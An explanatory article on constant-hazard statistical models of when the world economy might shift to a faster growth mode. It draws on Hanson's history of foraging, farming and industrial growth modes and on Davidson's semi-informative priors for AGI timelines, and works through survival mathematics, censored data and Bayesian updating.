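# Constant-hazard models of transitions between economic growth modes

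## Growth modes in the history of world output

A constant-hazard model of growth modes is a statistical forecast of when, if ever, the world economy will start growing much faster. Such a change appears to have happened twice, first when people took up farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. The model treats the long phases between these changes as comparable and assumes that a phase has the same chance of ending each time the economy doubles in size. It estimates that chance from the phases that have already ended. Because the model uses no information about present technology, its result depends heavily on an account of history in which output grew in a few long phases, each at a fairly steady rate and each far faster than the one before. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave that account in a paper he revised several times between 1998 and 2000.

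World product is all the goods and services that people produce in a year. Hanson measures it by the number of people it could support at subsistence, the minimum a population needs to maintain itself. While nearly everyone lived near that minimum, world product in this unit was close to the size of the population. In a rich world, it is many times larger.

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in equal periods of time. Its doubling time, D, is then constant, and after t years it has multiplied by 2^(t/D). An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by about 4.7 percent a year, while one that doubles every 900 years grows by less than 0.08 percent a year, too little to notice in a lifetime. Growth can also be counted in doublings rather than years. Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024, whether they take 150 years or two million.

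Past growth rates span five orders of magnitude, according to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, so no single exponential describes all of history. Hanson divides history into growth modes, long periods in which world product grows at a roughly constant rate. The usual three are foraging (he writes "hunting"), farming and industry, and a transition is the change from one mode to the next. Other scholars see one continuous acceleration, known as hyperbolic growth, with no separate modes.

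### The two-million-year series

Direct estimates of world product reach back only a century or two, so any longer series has to be a reconstruction. Hanson took most of his from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* (1998), in which the economic historian J. Bradford De Long multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per head. De Long took the population figures from the economist Michael Kremer and the income figures since 1820 from the economic historian Angus Maddison.

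De Long estimated earlier incomes from the correlation between world population growth and average income. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, an extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed that the same relation had held throughout the past and used it to estimate income from the rate of population growth. The resulting incomes stay between $89 and $195 from one million B.C. to 1800, while population rises about 7,000-fold, so almost all the growth in his output series before the Industrial Revolution comes from population.

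De Long also adjusted for new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of present spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and ordinary price comparisons miss the benefit of having them. He therefore multiplied the growth of income per head since 1800 by four, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary, and he also published a series without this adjustment. The adjustment adds two doublings to the industrial phase.

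Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used De Long's preferred series from 10,000 B.C. onward. He replaced the earlier figures, which came from a single 1960 source, with two population estimates from later work on human genetics and prehistory: about ten thousand people at two million B.C., and about half a million at a date he coded as 750,000 B.C. The resulting series has 54 points.

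The evidence for steady growth among foragers is thin. There are only three population figures, including De Long's four million people in 10,000 B.C. Population doubled about once every 220,000 years between the first and second figures, and about once every 250,000 years between the second and third. These rates are close, but three points are too few to show much about what happened in between, and the genetic work that Hanson cites only failed to rule out exponential growth. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson concedes that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

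### Two ways of joining the modes

Hanson first modelled the series as a sum of exponentials. Each term is like a small economy with its own fixed growth rate. A fast-growing term that starts from almost nothing barely affects the total for most of history, then overtakes the slower terms and largely determines how fast the total grows. Farming is an example, since populations that lived on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before they became dominant.

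He chose the sizes and rates of the terms to minimise the squared errors in the logarithm of world product. He used the logarithm because output rose by so many powers of ten that a fit to the raw numbers would depend almost entirely on the twentieth century. Four terms gave an average error of 1.8 percent by his measure, and the main errors were in swings that lasted roughly 500 to 1,500 years. Three terms fitted visibly worse. But one of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponded to nothing recognisable in history and seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

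His second model deals with that passage directly. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y by a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a governs how abruptly the new mode takes over. When a = 1, total output is the sum of the modes' outputs. When a is very large, total output equals the output of the larger mode, and growth switches at once to the faster rate. As a falls towards zero, the transition becomes more gradual. Hanson reads a power above 1 as a sign that the new mode substituted for the old, and a power below 1 as a sign that the two complemented each other.

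He estimated 2.4 for the farming transition and 0.094 for the industrial one. Both values make some historical sense. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools. The CES model needs only three exponential terms, has as many free parameters as the four-term sum, and has a total squared error 8.5 percent smaller. Hanson calls that gain modest, though he prefers the CES version. The figures from his revision of May 2000 are these:

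| Mode | Doubling time (CES) | Begins to dominate (CES) | Doublings of world product (CES) | Doubling time (sum) | Begins to dominate (sum) | Doublings of world product (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 B.C. | 8.9 | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 B.C. | 8.7 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 B.C. | 7.6 | 860 years | 4700 B.C. | 7.5 |
| Unnamed term | none | none | none | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
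| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 15 years | 1903 | more than 6.3 |

Hanson also lists an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about 16 times, roughly once every 34 million years. He includes it for comparison and notes that it is not obviously growth in world product.

### Why industry doubles every 6.3 years on paper

The low CES power explains two odd entries in the industry row. The doubling time is 6.3 years, although the world economy has never doubled that fast, and the mode has completed more than nine doublings by 2000, although it only begins to dominate in 2020.

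Under the CES formula, the growth rate of total output is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes, with weight y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. When a is small, this weight rises very slowly. On Hanson's estimates, it takes about 430 years to rise from one tenth to nine tenths in the industrial transition. With an ordinary sum, the same rise would take about 40 years. The historical record contains nothing so sudden, which is why the first model needed its extra 58-year term. The farming transition took about 2,400 years by the same measure, a tiny fraction of the 224,000 years foragers took to double their output. Even the slow industrial transition fits within one 909-year doubling of the farming economy. Both transitions are consistent with Hanson's later summary in Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, where each transition takes less than one doubling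 time of the mode before it.

The 6.3-year doubling time applies to the industrial term alone, and world output would grow that fast only once the transition was complete. In 2000 the weight on the industrial term works out to about 45 percent. That term grows at a continuous rate of 11 percent a year and the farming term adds almost nothing, so total output grows about 5 percent a year and doubles in about 14 years. Hanson gives the observed doubling time as roughly 15 years.

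Under this explanation, the CES model predicts further acceleration, with the weight reaching one half and the doubling time falling to about twelve and a half years by 2020. This does not seem to have happened. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019 to $74 trillion, which makes the latest doubling time about 19 years. Part of the gap is probably due to measurement, since ordinary output figures include nothing like De Long's adjustment for new goods. Still, the 6.3-year doubling time is best treated as an extrapolation from a curve, and the 15-year one as a description of the economy people have lived in.

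Hanson counts a mode's doublings by comparing world product at the end of its period with what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then. The industrial period has not ended, so he compares actual output with what the world would have produced if farming had continued at its old pace. Output around 2000 was nearly 600 times larger, which is 9.2 doublings. Complementary modes produce far more together than either would alone, so the industrial term can raise output this much well before it overtakes the farming term.

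Hanson tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions for the next century with actual growth. World product rose 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted a factor of 35, and the CES model only 22, mainly because it placed the industrial crossover at about 2060 instead of 2020. The CES model's estimate of the new doubling time, 6.4 years, hardly differed from its estimate using the full data. Hanson concluded that the models are less reliable about timing than about growth rates. The test counts somewhat against the CES model, which he prefers.

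### Similar in doublings, different in years

On the CES dates, foraging lasted nearly two million years and farming about 6,900, a ratio of almost 300 to one. Yet the two phases contain similar numbers of doublings. World product doubled 8.9 times during foraging and 7.6 times during farming, growing by factors of about 480 and 190. The sum of exponentials gives 8.7 and 7.5 doublings, so the similarity holds under both models. The rest of the constant-hazard argument relies on phases having similar numbers of doublings despite their very different lengths in years.

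Hanson (2000) repeated the point in the abstract of the December 2000 version, writing that each mode raises world product "by a factor of a few hundred". He also shortened the doubling time of a possible next mode from weeks, in the May version, to days. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a simpler account written for IEEE Spectrum eight years later, he counted nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, with doubling times of a quarter of a million years, 900 years and 15 years respectively. Industry has already had more doublings than either earlier mode, so another transition seems overdue if the number of doublings is similar across the three. Hanson reached a later date, around 2075, only by comparing industry with the 16 doublings of brain growth.

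Hanson suggests that the pattern may arise because a new mode is unworkable in an economy below a certain size, density or level of technology. Farming or industry could then have begun only once world product reached some threshold, however long that took. If so, the amount of growth is a more natural measure of how far a phase has run than the number of years. A threshold would explain why size matters, but not why successive thresholds should lie about eight doublings apart. With only two completed phases, the resemblance could easily be luck. Hanson wrote in December 2000 that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

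Hanson did not turn the counts into a rate, but asked when the industrial phase would end if it lasted for as many doublings as one or another of its predecessors, which yields a handful of separate dates. In the essay *Phase transitions and AGI*, Ege Erdil treated the two completed phases as evidence about a single unknown chance of a transition per doubling. He entered foraging as 8.9 doublings, which matches Hanson's CES figure, and farming as 7.5, which matches Hanson's sum-of-exponentials figure. Both numbers are within 0.2 doublings of what either of Hanson's models gives, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the data.

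## What a constant rate per doubling means

A hazard rate is the chance, per unit of exposure, that something ends, given that it has not ended yet. Actuaries count exposure to death in years of life, and the hazard rises steeply through adulthood. In the growth-mode model, exposure is growth, counted in doublings of world product. The hazard r is constant, so foraging, farming and industry all have the same chance of ending in each doubling, however many doublings have passed.

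Suppose r is 0.1 per doubling, a round number close to what the completed phases suggest. Divide one doubling into a hundred steps of equal percentage growth. In each step the phase has a 0.1 percent chance of ending and a 99.9 percent chance of surviving. It gets through the whole doubling only if it survives all hundred steps, and the chance of that is 0.999^100, or about 90.5 percent. As the steps become finer, the chance of surviving x more doublings approaches

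S(x) = exp(−rx)

The chance of a transition within one doubling is therefore 9.5 percent. It is slightly below 10 percent because a phase that ends early in the doubling cannot end again later in it. The chance is 39 percent over five doublings and 63 percent over ten.

The median wait, at which S(x) reaches one half, is x = ln 2 / r, or 6.9 doublings at r = 0.1. The mean wait is 1/r, or ten doublings, which is longer than the median because a minority of phases last a very long time. One phase in ten would end within about one doubling, and one in ten would last for more than 23.

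### Why no phase is overdue

With a constant hazard, how much a phase has already grown does not affect how much more it is likely to grow. A phase survives ten doublings with probability exp(−10r) and 10 + x doublings with probability exp(−r(10 + x)). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a phase that has survived ten doublings will survive x more. The result is exp(−rx), the same as the chance that a new phase survives x doublings. Statisticians call this property memorylessness. Radioactive atoms also have it, since an atom that has lasted a thousand years is as likely to decay tomorrow as a new atom of the same isotope.

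Under a constant hazard, the median wait for a transition after ten doublings is another 6.9 doublings, the same as at the start. The doublings that have already passed therefore don't make the next transition overdue, although Hanson's comparison of phases made it look that way.

Two phases with the same constant hazard usually contain quite different numbers of doublings. The chance that they are as close in ratio as 7.5 and 8.9 doublings is only about 8.5 percent, whatever the value of r. Under this model, the similarity that made doublings look like a natural unit is therefore a mild coincidence. It would be less of a coincidence if the hazard rose during a phase.

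Memorylessness holds only when the rate r is known. When r is uncertain, long survival is evidence that r is low, so the forecast should move later. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for Open Philanthropy, gives an extreme example involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Davidson thinks a 1 in 300 chance per year is a reasonable starting estimate for its invention, but that nobody should keep to it after 10,000 years of failed effort. A forecaster who treated the chance as known would have to keep to it. Similarly, the ten doublings that industry has already lasted make a transition in the next doubling look less likely rather than overdue.

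### From doublings to years

Dividing the hazard per doubling, r, by the doubling time in years, D, gives a yearly hazard of r/D. The median wait is D ln 2 / r years. The table uses r = 0.1 with Hanson's doubling times for foraging and farming, and with a present-day economy that doubles every 20 years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Yearly hazard | Median wait for a transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.000045% | 1.6 million years |
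| Farming | 909 years | 0.011% | 6,300 years |
| Industry | 20 years | 0.5% | 139 years |

The hazard per doubling is the same for farming and industry, but the yearly hazard is about 45 times higher for industry. A transition is more likely in a given year now than in the Middle Ages only because the economy now grows much faster.

Any date the model produces therefore depends on a forecast of ordinary growth. If world product doubles every 20 years, a century contains five doublings and has a 39 percent chance of a transition. With a 15-year doubling time the chance rises to 49 percent, and with a 30-year doubling time it falls to 28 percent. The timing of growth within the century doesn't matter, so a boom followed by a slump gives the same chance as steady growth to the same final level.

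The conversion gives strange results for a much faster economy. Hanson has put the doubling time of a possible next mode at days or weeks. If that mode doubled every two weeks and had the same hazard per doubling, its median life would be 14 weeks. This is reason to doubt that one value of r could hold for every future mode, though it does not affect a forecast of when the present mode will end.

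### How much output grows before a phase ends

A phase that lasts x doublings multiplies output by a factor f = 2^x, so x = ln f / ln 2. Putting this into the survival formula gives the chance that output grows by more than a factor f before the phase ends:

P(growth factor > f) = f^(−r / ln 2)

This is a power law, so multiplying f by a given number always reduces the chance in the same proportion. At r = 0.1 the exponent is about 0.14, and each tenfold increase in f reduces the chance by only 28 percent. The median growth factor is about 122. One phase in ten would multiply output by more than 8.5 million, and one in a hundred by more than 70 trillion.

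The mean growth factor is infinite. Each extra doubling makes the factor twice as large but reduces the chance of reaching it by less than a tenth, so the contribution of longer phases to the mean grows without limit. The mean is finite only if r exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), which would give a phase more than an even chance of ending in each doubling. Nothing in the record suggests a hazard that high.

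Physical constraints would limit how far a real economy could grow, cutting off the far end of this distribution. The mean growth factor would then be finite, but its value would depend almost entirely on where the limit lay. The number of doublings has a finite mean even without a limit, which makes it a better unit for forecasts. Its mean is ten and its median is 6.9. An average of ten doublings does not imply an average growth factor of 1,024.

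### How much the clock decides

The same mathematics works with other measures of exposure, and the choice of measure, or clock, can matter more than anything else in the calculation. If the clock is years, two transitions in about two million years give a constant hazard of one in a million per year, or a 0.01 percent chance of a transition in the next century. With a hazard of 0.1 per doubling and five doublings in the century, the chance is 39 percent. The forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 4,000, although both use the same two transitions and assume a constant rate.

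A constant yearly hazard fits the record badly. If foraging and farming had the same yearly hazard, their lengths would differ by at least the observed factor of 290 in only about 0.7 percent of cases. Years of foraging also seem a poor measure of the opportunity for a transition, because world product grew by less than a two-thousandth of a doubling in a typical century, which left very little room for anything new to arise.

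The two phases are almost as equal in person-years as in doublings, so rejecting a constant hazard per calendar year does not establish a constant hazard per doubling. If output equalled population and grew at Hanson's steady rates, foragers lived about 1.5 trillion person-years in total and people in the farming era about 1.2 trillion. A century with ten billion people alive would add another trillion. A constant hazard per person-year would therefore also put the chance of a transition in the next century in the tens of percent, but that chance would depend on how many people were alive, not on how fast output grew.

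A better argument for using doublings is that the relevant scale is unknown. If a new mode becomes workable only at some threshold of output, as Hanson suggested, and nobody knows even roughly how many digits that threshold has, a natural choice is to spread the probability evenly over equal percentage increases in output. Giving every additional unit of output an equal chance would concentrate nearly all the probability within one or two powers of ten. Davidson rejects measuring progress toward AGI by absolute amounts of research effort for the same reason, because doing so implies more confidence about the difficulty of AGI than anyone should have.

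Davidson also derives a percentage clock from a standard economic model of research:

Ȧ = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ the speed at which it improves, L the number of researchers and δ a constant. The power φ describes how far earlier progress helps or hinders later work. Davidson takes φ to be below 1, because in the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology kept improving at a roughly constant percentage rate. With φ below 1, the level of technology depends on R, the total of all research done so far:

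A = kR^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ)

If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2, and each 1 percent added to total research raises the level of technology by about 2 percent. If every 1 percent improvement in technology has the same chance of producing the invention, then each 1 percent added to total research also has a constant chance of producing it. The assumption about technology is the weak point. Davidson supports it partly with an impression that major breakthroughs do not become more frequent with each successive 1 percent of progress.

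Applying this argument to growth modes also requires using output as a proxy for technology. Output can double when more people farm more land in the same way, and the model counts that doubling the same as one that comes from invention. The result also depends on how output is measured. At r = 0.1, the two doublings from De Long's adjustment for new goods carry an 18 percent chance of a transition, so a statistical choice about how to value new products adds as much exposure as 40 years of growth.

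Transitions may also have causes that have little to do with output or research. If farming required the warmer, steadier climate that followed the last ice age, its date depended partly on when the ice age ended. Hanson also noticed the similar numbers of doublings only after he had fitted his curves to the data. With only two completed phases, a search through possible clocks is likely to find several that make the phases look alike. The doublings clock is a reasonable choice and clearly better than plain years, but there is too little data to favor it over the other candidates.

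### Davidson's comparison of clocks

Davidson's report is the most thorough study of how the choice of clock affects this kind of forecast. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a research field, and who heard each year only how much effort the field had put in and that it had not yet succeeded. He then asks what that person could reasonably have believed about AGI. The method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. Like the growth-mode model, it treats history as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success.

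Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every chance of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. With 64 failed years by 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20 percent. But the rule also implies that the researchers of 1956 had an even chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Using monthly instead of yearly trials raises the ten-year figure to 99 percent, although the problem is the same.

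To avoid these results, Davidson uses a more general rule with four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success before any failures have occurred. The number of "virtual successes" controls how quickly failures lower that chance, with a smaller number making it fall faster. The start-time determines which failures count, and the trial definition is the clock. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success after n failures is

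1 / (N + n/v)

The central case has N = 300, v = 1 and a start in 1956. After 64 years without success, the chance of success is 1 in 364 for the next year and about 4 percent over the next 16 years. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, mistakenly gives this 4 percent forecast as the first-trial probability, which is 1 in 300.

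Nobody had built AGI, so Davidson could not estimate the first-trial probability from past successes. The figure of 1 in 300 comes from comparisons with other ambitious technologies, mathematical conjectures and inventions that transformed society, and Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak. One of them closely resembles the growth-mode model. Davidson assumes that two transformative events have occurred in history and that the yearly chance of another is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives about 1 in 130 for a modern year, which Davidson treats as an upper limit because AGI is only one possible transformative event. In the growth-mode model, a hazard of 0.1 per doubling with a 20-year doubling time gives 1 in 200 a year.

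The choice of clock matters most when the count begins early. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so one could start in 5000 B.C. Counting calendar years then adds almost 7,000 failed trials, and the AGI forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2 to 0.22 percent. As Epoch AI points out, this calculation gives an ancient year the same chance of producing AGI as a modern one. Davidson instead weights each year by the percentage growth of world output, scaled so that an average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial. The seven millennia before 1956 then count as 220 trials, and the forecast rises to 2.7 percent.

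Weighting years by percentage growth amounts to counting doublings, so this directly tests the growth-mode model's use of doublings as its measure of time. Davidson also tried weighting years by world population, which gives 2.9 percent, and by growth in French income per head as a stand-in for technological progress, which gives 3.1 percent. Nearly all the recovery comes from giving ancient years less weight, and it matters little which of the three weightings is used.

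For the period since 1956, Davidson compares calendar years with two measures of effort. A researcher-year trial is a 1 percent increase in all the research done so far. A compute trial is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. The chances of AGI by 2036 are as follows:

| Clock | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
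| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The researcher-year forecast is higher because AI research was growing unusually fast. Davidson assumed that total research in a typical field grows by 4.3 percent a year, and that in AI it grew by 11 percent. A calendar year of AI research therefore contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The extra trials add failures before 2020 as well as opportunities after it, but the opportunities matter more because the first-trial probability is so low.

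Compute was growing faster still, because prices were falling and budgets were growing, and Davidson expected both trends to continue. The change of clock explains only part of the rise from 4 to 15 percent. For compute, Davidson also gave half the weight to a much later start-time, which removes most of the failures from the count.

These forecasts date from March 2021, use failures up to the end of 2020, and do not account for later progress in AI. Davidson's overall estimate, which combined the three clocks and allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, was 8 percent by 2036, or 4.6 percent if nobody built AGI by 2025. The first-trial probability affected the results more than any other input, including the clock. The growth-mode model can draw on two completed phases to estimate this probability, so it depends less on judgment about the rate and more on the choice of clock.

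### Stagnation and collapse

If transitions occur at a constant rate per doubling, an economy that never grows has zero chance of a transition, however long it lasts, because it never doubles. This follows from the definition of exposure, not from evidence about stagnant economies. A population of constant size could still experiment and accumulate knowledge while its yearly output stayed the same.

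Davidson's researcher-year clock treats stagnation differently because it uses a running total. If the number of researchers stops growing, the total still rises, but each further 1 percent takes longer to add, so trials become rarer. They stop only if research stops. If the number of researchers grows by 4.3 percent a year until 2100 and then stays constant, this clock gives a 51 percent chance that AGI has still not arrived after 10,000 years of effort, compared with 3 percent when every calendar year counts equally.

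For growth modes too, one could use a running total, counting doublings of all the output the world has ever produced instead of doublings of yearly output. During steady growth the two counts agree, since the total grows at the same percentage rate as yearly output, but they diverge when growth stops. An economy that has long doubled every 20 years has produced about 29 times its current yearly output. If it then stagnated for a century, it would produce another 100 times its yearly output, and the total would double 2.2 times. At r = 0.1 this gives a 19 percent chance of a transition, while counting doublings of yearly output gives zero. Anyone who expects growth to slow sharply has to choose between the two counts. The two completed phases can't show which is right, because on Hanson's account both grew steadily.

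It is also unclear whether doublings during recovery from a collapse count as new exposure. Suppose a war or an epidemic cuts world product by three-quarters, and output then takes two doublings to return to its old level. At r = 0.1, the recovery carries an 18 percent chance of a transition if those doublings count, and none if they don't. Davidson's compute clock excludes recoveries, since a trial occurs only when someone uses more computation than anyone has used before. The threshold argument supports the same rule for output, because the economy has already been through those sizes without a transition. The case for exclusion is weaker if transitions come from the experiments people make while an economy is expanding, because a recovery could prompt new experiments.

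Hanson counts doublings by comparing levels of output, so any losses and recoveries in between cancel. A rate estimated from net growth should also be applied to future net growth, which is a reason to leave recoveries out. Counting future recoveries would require adding past ones to the foraging and farming eras first. That would increase the number of doublings without adding any transitions, and so lower the estimate of r.

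## Estimating the rate from two completed phases

The hazard of 0.1 per doubling was a round number. A proper estimate requires the lengths of all three phases. Foraging lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.5, and Erdil adds about 10 for industry, which has not ended. The growth-mode rates, chances and waiting times below are calculated from those three lengths, except for a few figures that Erdil gives himself.

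### Counting the unfinished phase

Statisticians call industry a censored observation because the transition had not happened when observation stopped. Censoring is common in medical studies, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. Treating industry as if it had ended after ten doublings would count a transition that had not occurred, while leaving it out would discard ten doublings in which a transition could have happened but did not.

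Hanson's comparison of phases using the CES figures gave 1976 and 1996 as dates for the next transition, but both dates had already passed when he revised the paper in May 2000.

A better method starts from the likelihood of a rate, which measures how probable the observed record would be if that rate were the true one. A phase that ended after x doublings had to survive that long, which has probability exp(−rx), and then end, which brings in a factor of r. An unfinished phase has only had to survive. As Rodríguez, in *Censoring and The Likelihood Function*, explains, completed and censored cases share the survival term, and only a completed case also brings in the hazard. The three phases therefore contribute:

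- Foraging: r exp(−8.9r)
- Farming: r exp(−7.5r)
- Industry: exp(−10r)

Multiplying them gives the likelihood of the whole record:

L(r) = r² exp(−26.4r)

The best-fitting rate is the one that makes L as large as possible. It is easier to find from the logarithm, 2 ln r − 26.4r, which peaks in the same place. The slope of the logarithm is 2/r − 26.4, and this is zero when

r = 2/26.4 = 0.076

The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore 7.6 percent per doubling. In general, this estimate is the number of events divided by the total exposure. Rodríguez notes that demographers define a death rate the same way. At this rate, the median wait for a transition is 9.1 doublings and the mean wait is 13.2. If world product doubles every 20 years, the median wait is about 183 years.

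The estimate depends only on the number of transitions and the total number of doublings. Rodríguez shows that it is the same as if one had counted two random events over 26.4 doublings. If foraging had lasted one doubling and farming 25.4, the estimate would still be 7.6 percent. The two phases lasted a similar number of doublings, which made doublings seem like the natural unit of time, but this similarity does not affect the estimate.

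Dropping the unfinished phase raises the estimate to 2/16.4, or 12.2 percent per doubling, and shortens the median wait to 5.7 doublings. This biases the estimate, because the phases that have ended by any given date tend to be the short ones. Estimating human lifespans only from members of a school class who have already died would be the same mistake.

The likelihood method assumes that the point at which observation stops carries no information about how much longer the unfinished phase will last. Here, observation stops at the present because that is when the forecaster is writing, so the assumption seems reasonable. It would be less reasonable if people mostly took up growth-mode models when they already saw signs of a transition. But a baseline ignores such signs on purpose, and a forecaster can account for them afterwards.

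Erdil gives the rate as "around 10%" per doubling and the median wait as about 7 doublings. These figures are consistent with each other but fit his inputs less well, because 10% is a loose rounding of 7.6%. It also happens to lie almost exactly halfway between the estimates with and without the current phase. The rounding shortens the median wait by 2.2 doublings, or about 44 years at a 20-year doubling time.

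### Averaging over an unknown rate

The maximum-likelihood forecast uses only the best-fitting rate, 7.6 percent, although quite different rates fit the record nearly as well. A rate of 4 percent has 72 percent of the likelihood of the best-fitting rate, and a rate of 15 percent has 55 percent. A Bayesian forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts that the different rates imply. Each rate's weight is proportional to its prior weight, which is assigned before seeing any data, multiplied by its likelihood.

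The usual prior for someone with no idea of the rate is proportional to 1/r. It gives equal weight to equal ratios, so a rate between 1 and 2 percent is as plausible in advance as one between 10 and 20 percent. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive this prior from the idea that ignorance should not depend on units. A hazard of 0.1 per doubling is the same thing as a hazard of 0.33 per tenfold increase in output. If the unit changes by a factor c, a prior f keeps the same form and the same weights only if

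c f(cr) = f(r)

for every c and r, and this forces f to be proportional to 1/r. Sevilla and Erdil were writing about events in calendar time, but the mathematics is the same when the clock counts doublings.

The prior is not a true probability distribution, because its weights add up to infinity, with too much weight on rates near zero and on extremely high ones. The record removes both problems, since a completed transition makes a near-zero rate implausible and the time that passed without a transition does the same for an extremely high one. Joyce (2014), in *A short introduction to Bayesian statistics, part III*, calls the prior "know-nothing" and compares it to having seen no events in no time.

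Multiplying the prior by the likelihood leaves r exp(−26.4r). Scaled so that the total is one, the weights become

p(r) = 26.4² r exp(−26.4r)

This is a gamma distribution, a family that suits the problem because updating it requires only addition. As Joyce describes it, one of its two parameters counts events and the other keeps the total exposure. Its mean is the number of events divided by the exposure, so starting from the 1/r prior, the average rate always equals the maximum-likelihood estimate. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki state the same updating rule for waiting times, which is the form that completed phases take. The rule can be followed through history:

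| Point in the record | Transitions | Exposure (doublings) | Average rate per doubling | Median wait for the next transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of foraging | 1 | 8.9 | 11.2% | 8.9 doublings |
| End of farming | 2 | 16.4 | 12.2% | 6.8 doublings |
| Ten doublings into industry | 2 | 26.4 | 7.6% | 10.9 doublings |

Under the model, a forecaster at the end of the farming phase would have given the industrial phase a 39 percent chance of lasting at least ten doublings. The industrial phase's length so far is therefore not very surprising, even though it has lasted more doublings than either earlier phase.

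The medians in the table come from the last step, which averages over the rates. If the true rate is r, the industrial phase survives x more doublings with probability exp(−rx). Weighting this by p(r) and adding up over all rates gives

S(x) = ∫ exp(−rx) · 26.4² r exp(−26.4r) dr

The two exponentials combine into exp(−(26.4 + x)r), and the integral of r exp(−br) from zero to infinity is 1/b². The result is

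S(x) = (26.4 / (26.4 + x))² = (1 + x/26.4)^(−2)

This is the predictive distribution, which averages over the unknown rate. For two more doublings, S is (26.4/28.4)², or 0.864, so the chance of a transition is 13.6 percent. Over five doublings, it is 29 percent. S equals one half at the median, where x is 26.4 × (√2 − 1), or 10.9 doublings.

Erdil also ran a simulation, which gave about a 14 percent probability of a transition within the next two doublings. The formula agrees with this, but so does a fixed rate of 7.6 percent, which gives 14.1 percent, so the agreement is not evidence for averaging over the rate. A fixed rate of 10 percent gives 18 percent. Erdil's 14 percent and his 7-doubling median therefore don't seem to come from the same calculation, and quoting them together mixes a lower rate with a higher one.

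Averaging over possible rates lengthens the median from 9.1 to 10.9 doublings, although the average rate is still 7.6 percent, because a low rate lengthens the wait more than a high rate shortens it. Halving the estimated rate would add 9.1 doublings to the median, while doubling it would subtract only 4.6. The effect is strongest for very long waits. With the rate fixed at 7.6 percent, one phase in ten would last more than 30 further doublings. With an unknown rate, one in ten would last more than 57. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using such a formula for periods much longer than the record behind it, so the 57 mainly shows how uncertain the model's forecast is.

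### How the forecast changes if nothing happens

The chance of a transition per doubling, given that none has happened yet, can be read off the predictive formula. It is the rate at which S falls divided by S itself:

h(x) = 2 / (26.4 + x)

Today this effective hazard is 7.6 percent per doubling. After ten more doublings without a transition it would be 5.5 percent.

| Further doublings without a transition | Chance of getting this far | Effective hazard per doubling | Median further wait |
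|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.6% | 10.9 doublings |
| 5 | 71% | 6.4% | 13.0 doublings |
| 10 | 53% | 5.5% | 15.1 doublings |
| 20 | 32% | 4.3% | 19.2 doublings |

The forecaster's estimate of the hazard falls even though the true hazard stays constant. Suppose there were many economies, half with a hazard of 2 percent per doubling and half with 20 percent. The average hazard at the start would be 11 percent. After ten doublings, 82 percent of the low-hazard economies would still be in their original phase, but only 14 percent of the high-hazard ones. An economy picked from the survivors would have an 86 percent chance of being low-hazard, and the average hazard among the survivors would have dropped to 4.6 percent without any economy's own hazard changing.

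A forecaster who observes one economy and doesn't know its transition rate is in the same position as someone who has picked one of the survivors without knowing its type. After ten doublings without a transition, the median further wait is about four doublings longer.

Treating the rate as unknown rather than fixed makes little difference to forecasts for this century. At a 20-year doubling time, ten doublings take 200 years, so the effective hazard falls slowly in calendar time. Over the next five doublings, or 100 years, the chance of a transition is 29 percent with an unknown rate and 32 percent with a fixed one. The two forecasts differ clearly only after several centuries.

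### Laplace's rule and the size of a trial

Laplace's rule of succession, from which Davidson started his AGI forecasts, is an older answer to the same kind of question. After S successes in T trials, it gives the next trial a (S + 1)/(T + 2) chance of success. The rule works well for separate trials, such as coin tosses, but neither economic growth nor the passing of time divides naturally into trials.

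Sevilla and Erdil illustrate the problem with an imaginary region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as a single trial gets a 1 in 3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. A colleague who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 10 in 21, or 48 percent. If N is the number of trials in a decade, the chance of another quiet decade is

(N + 1) / (2N + 1)

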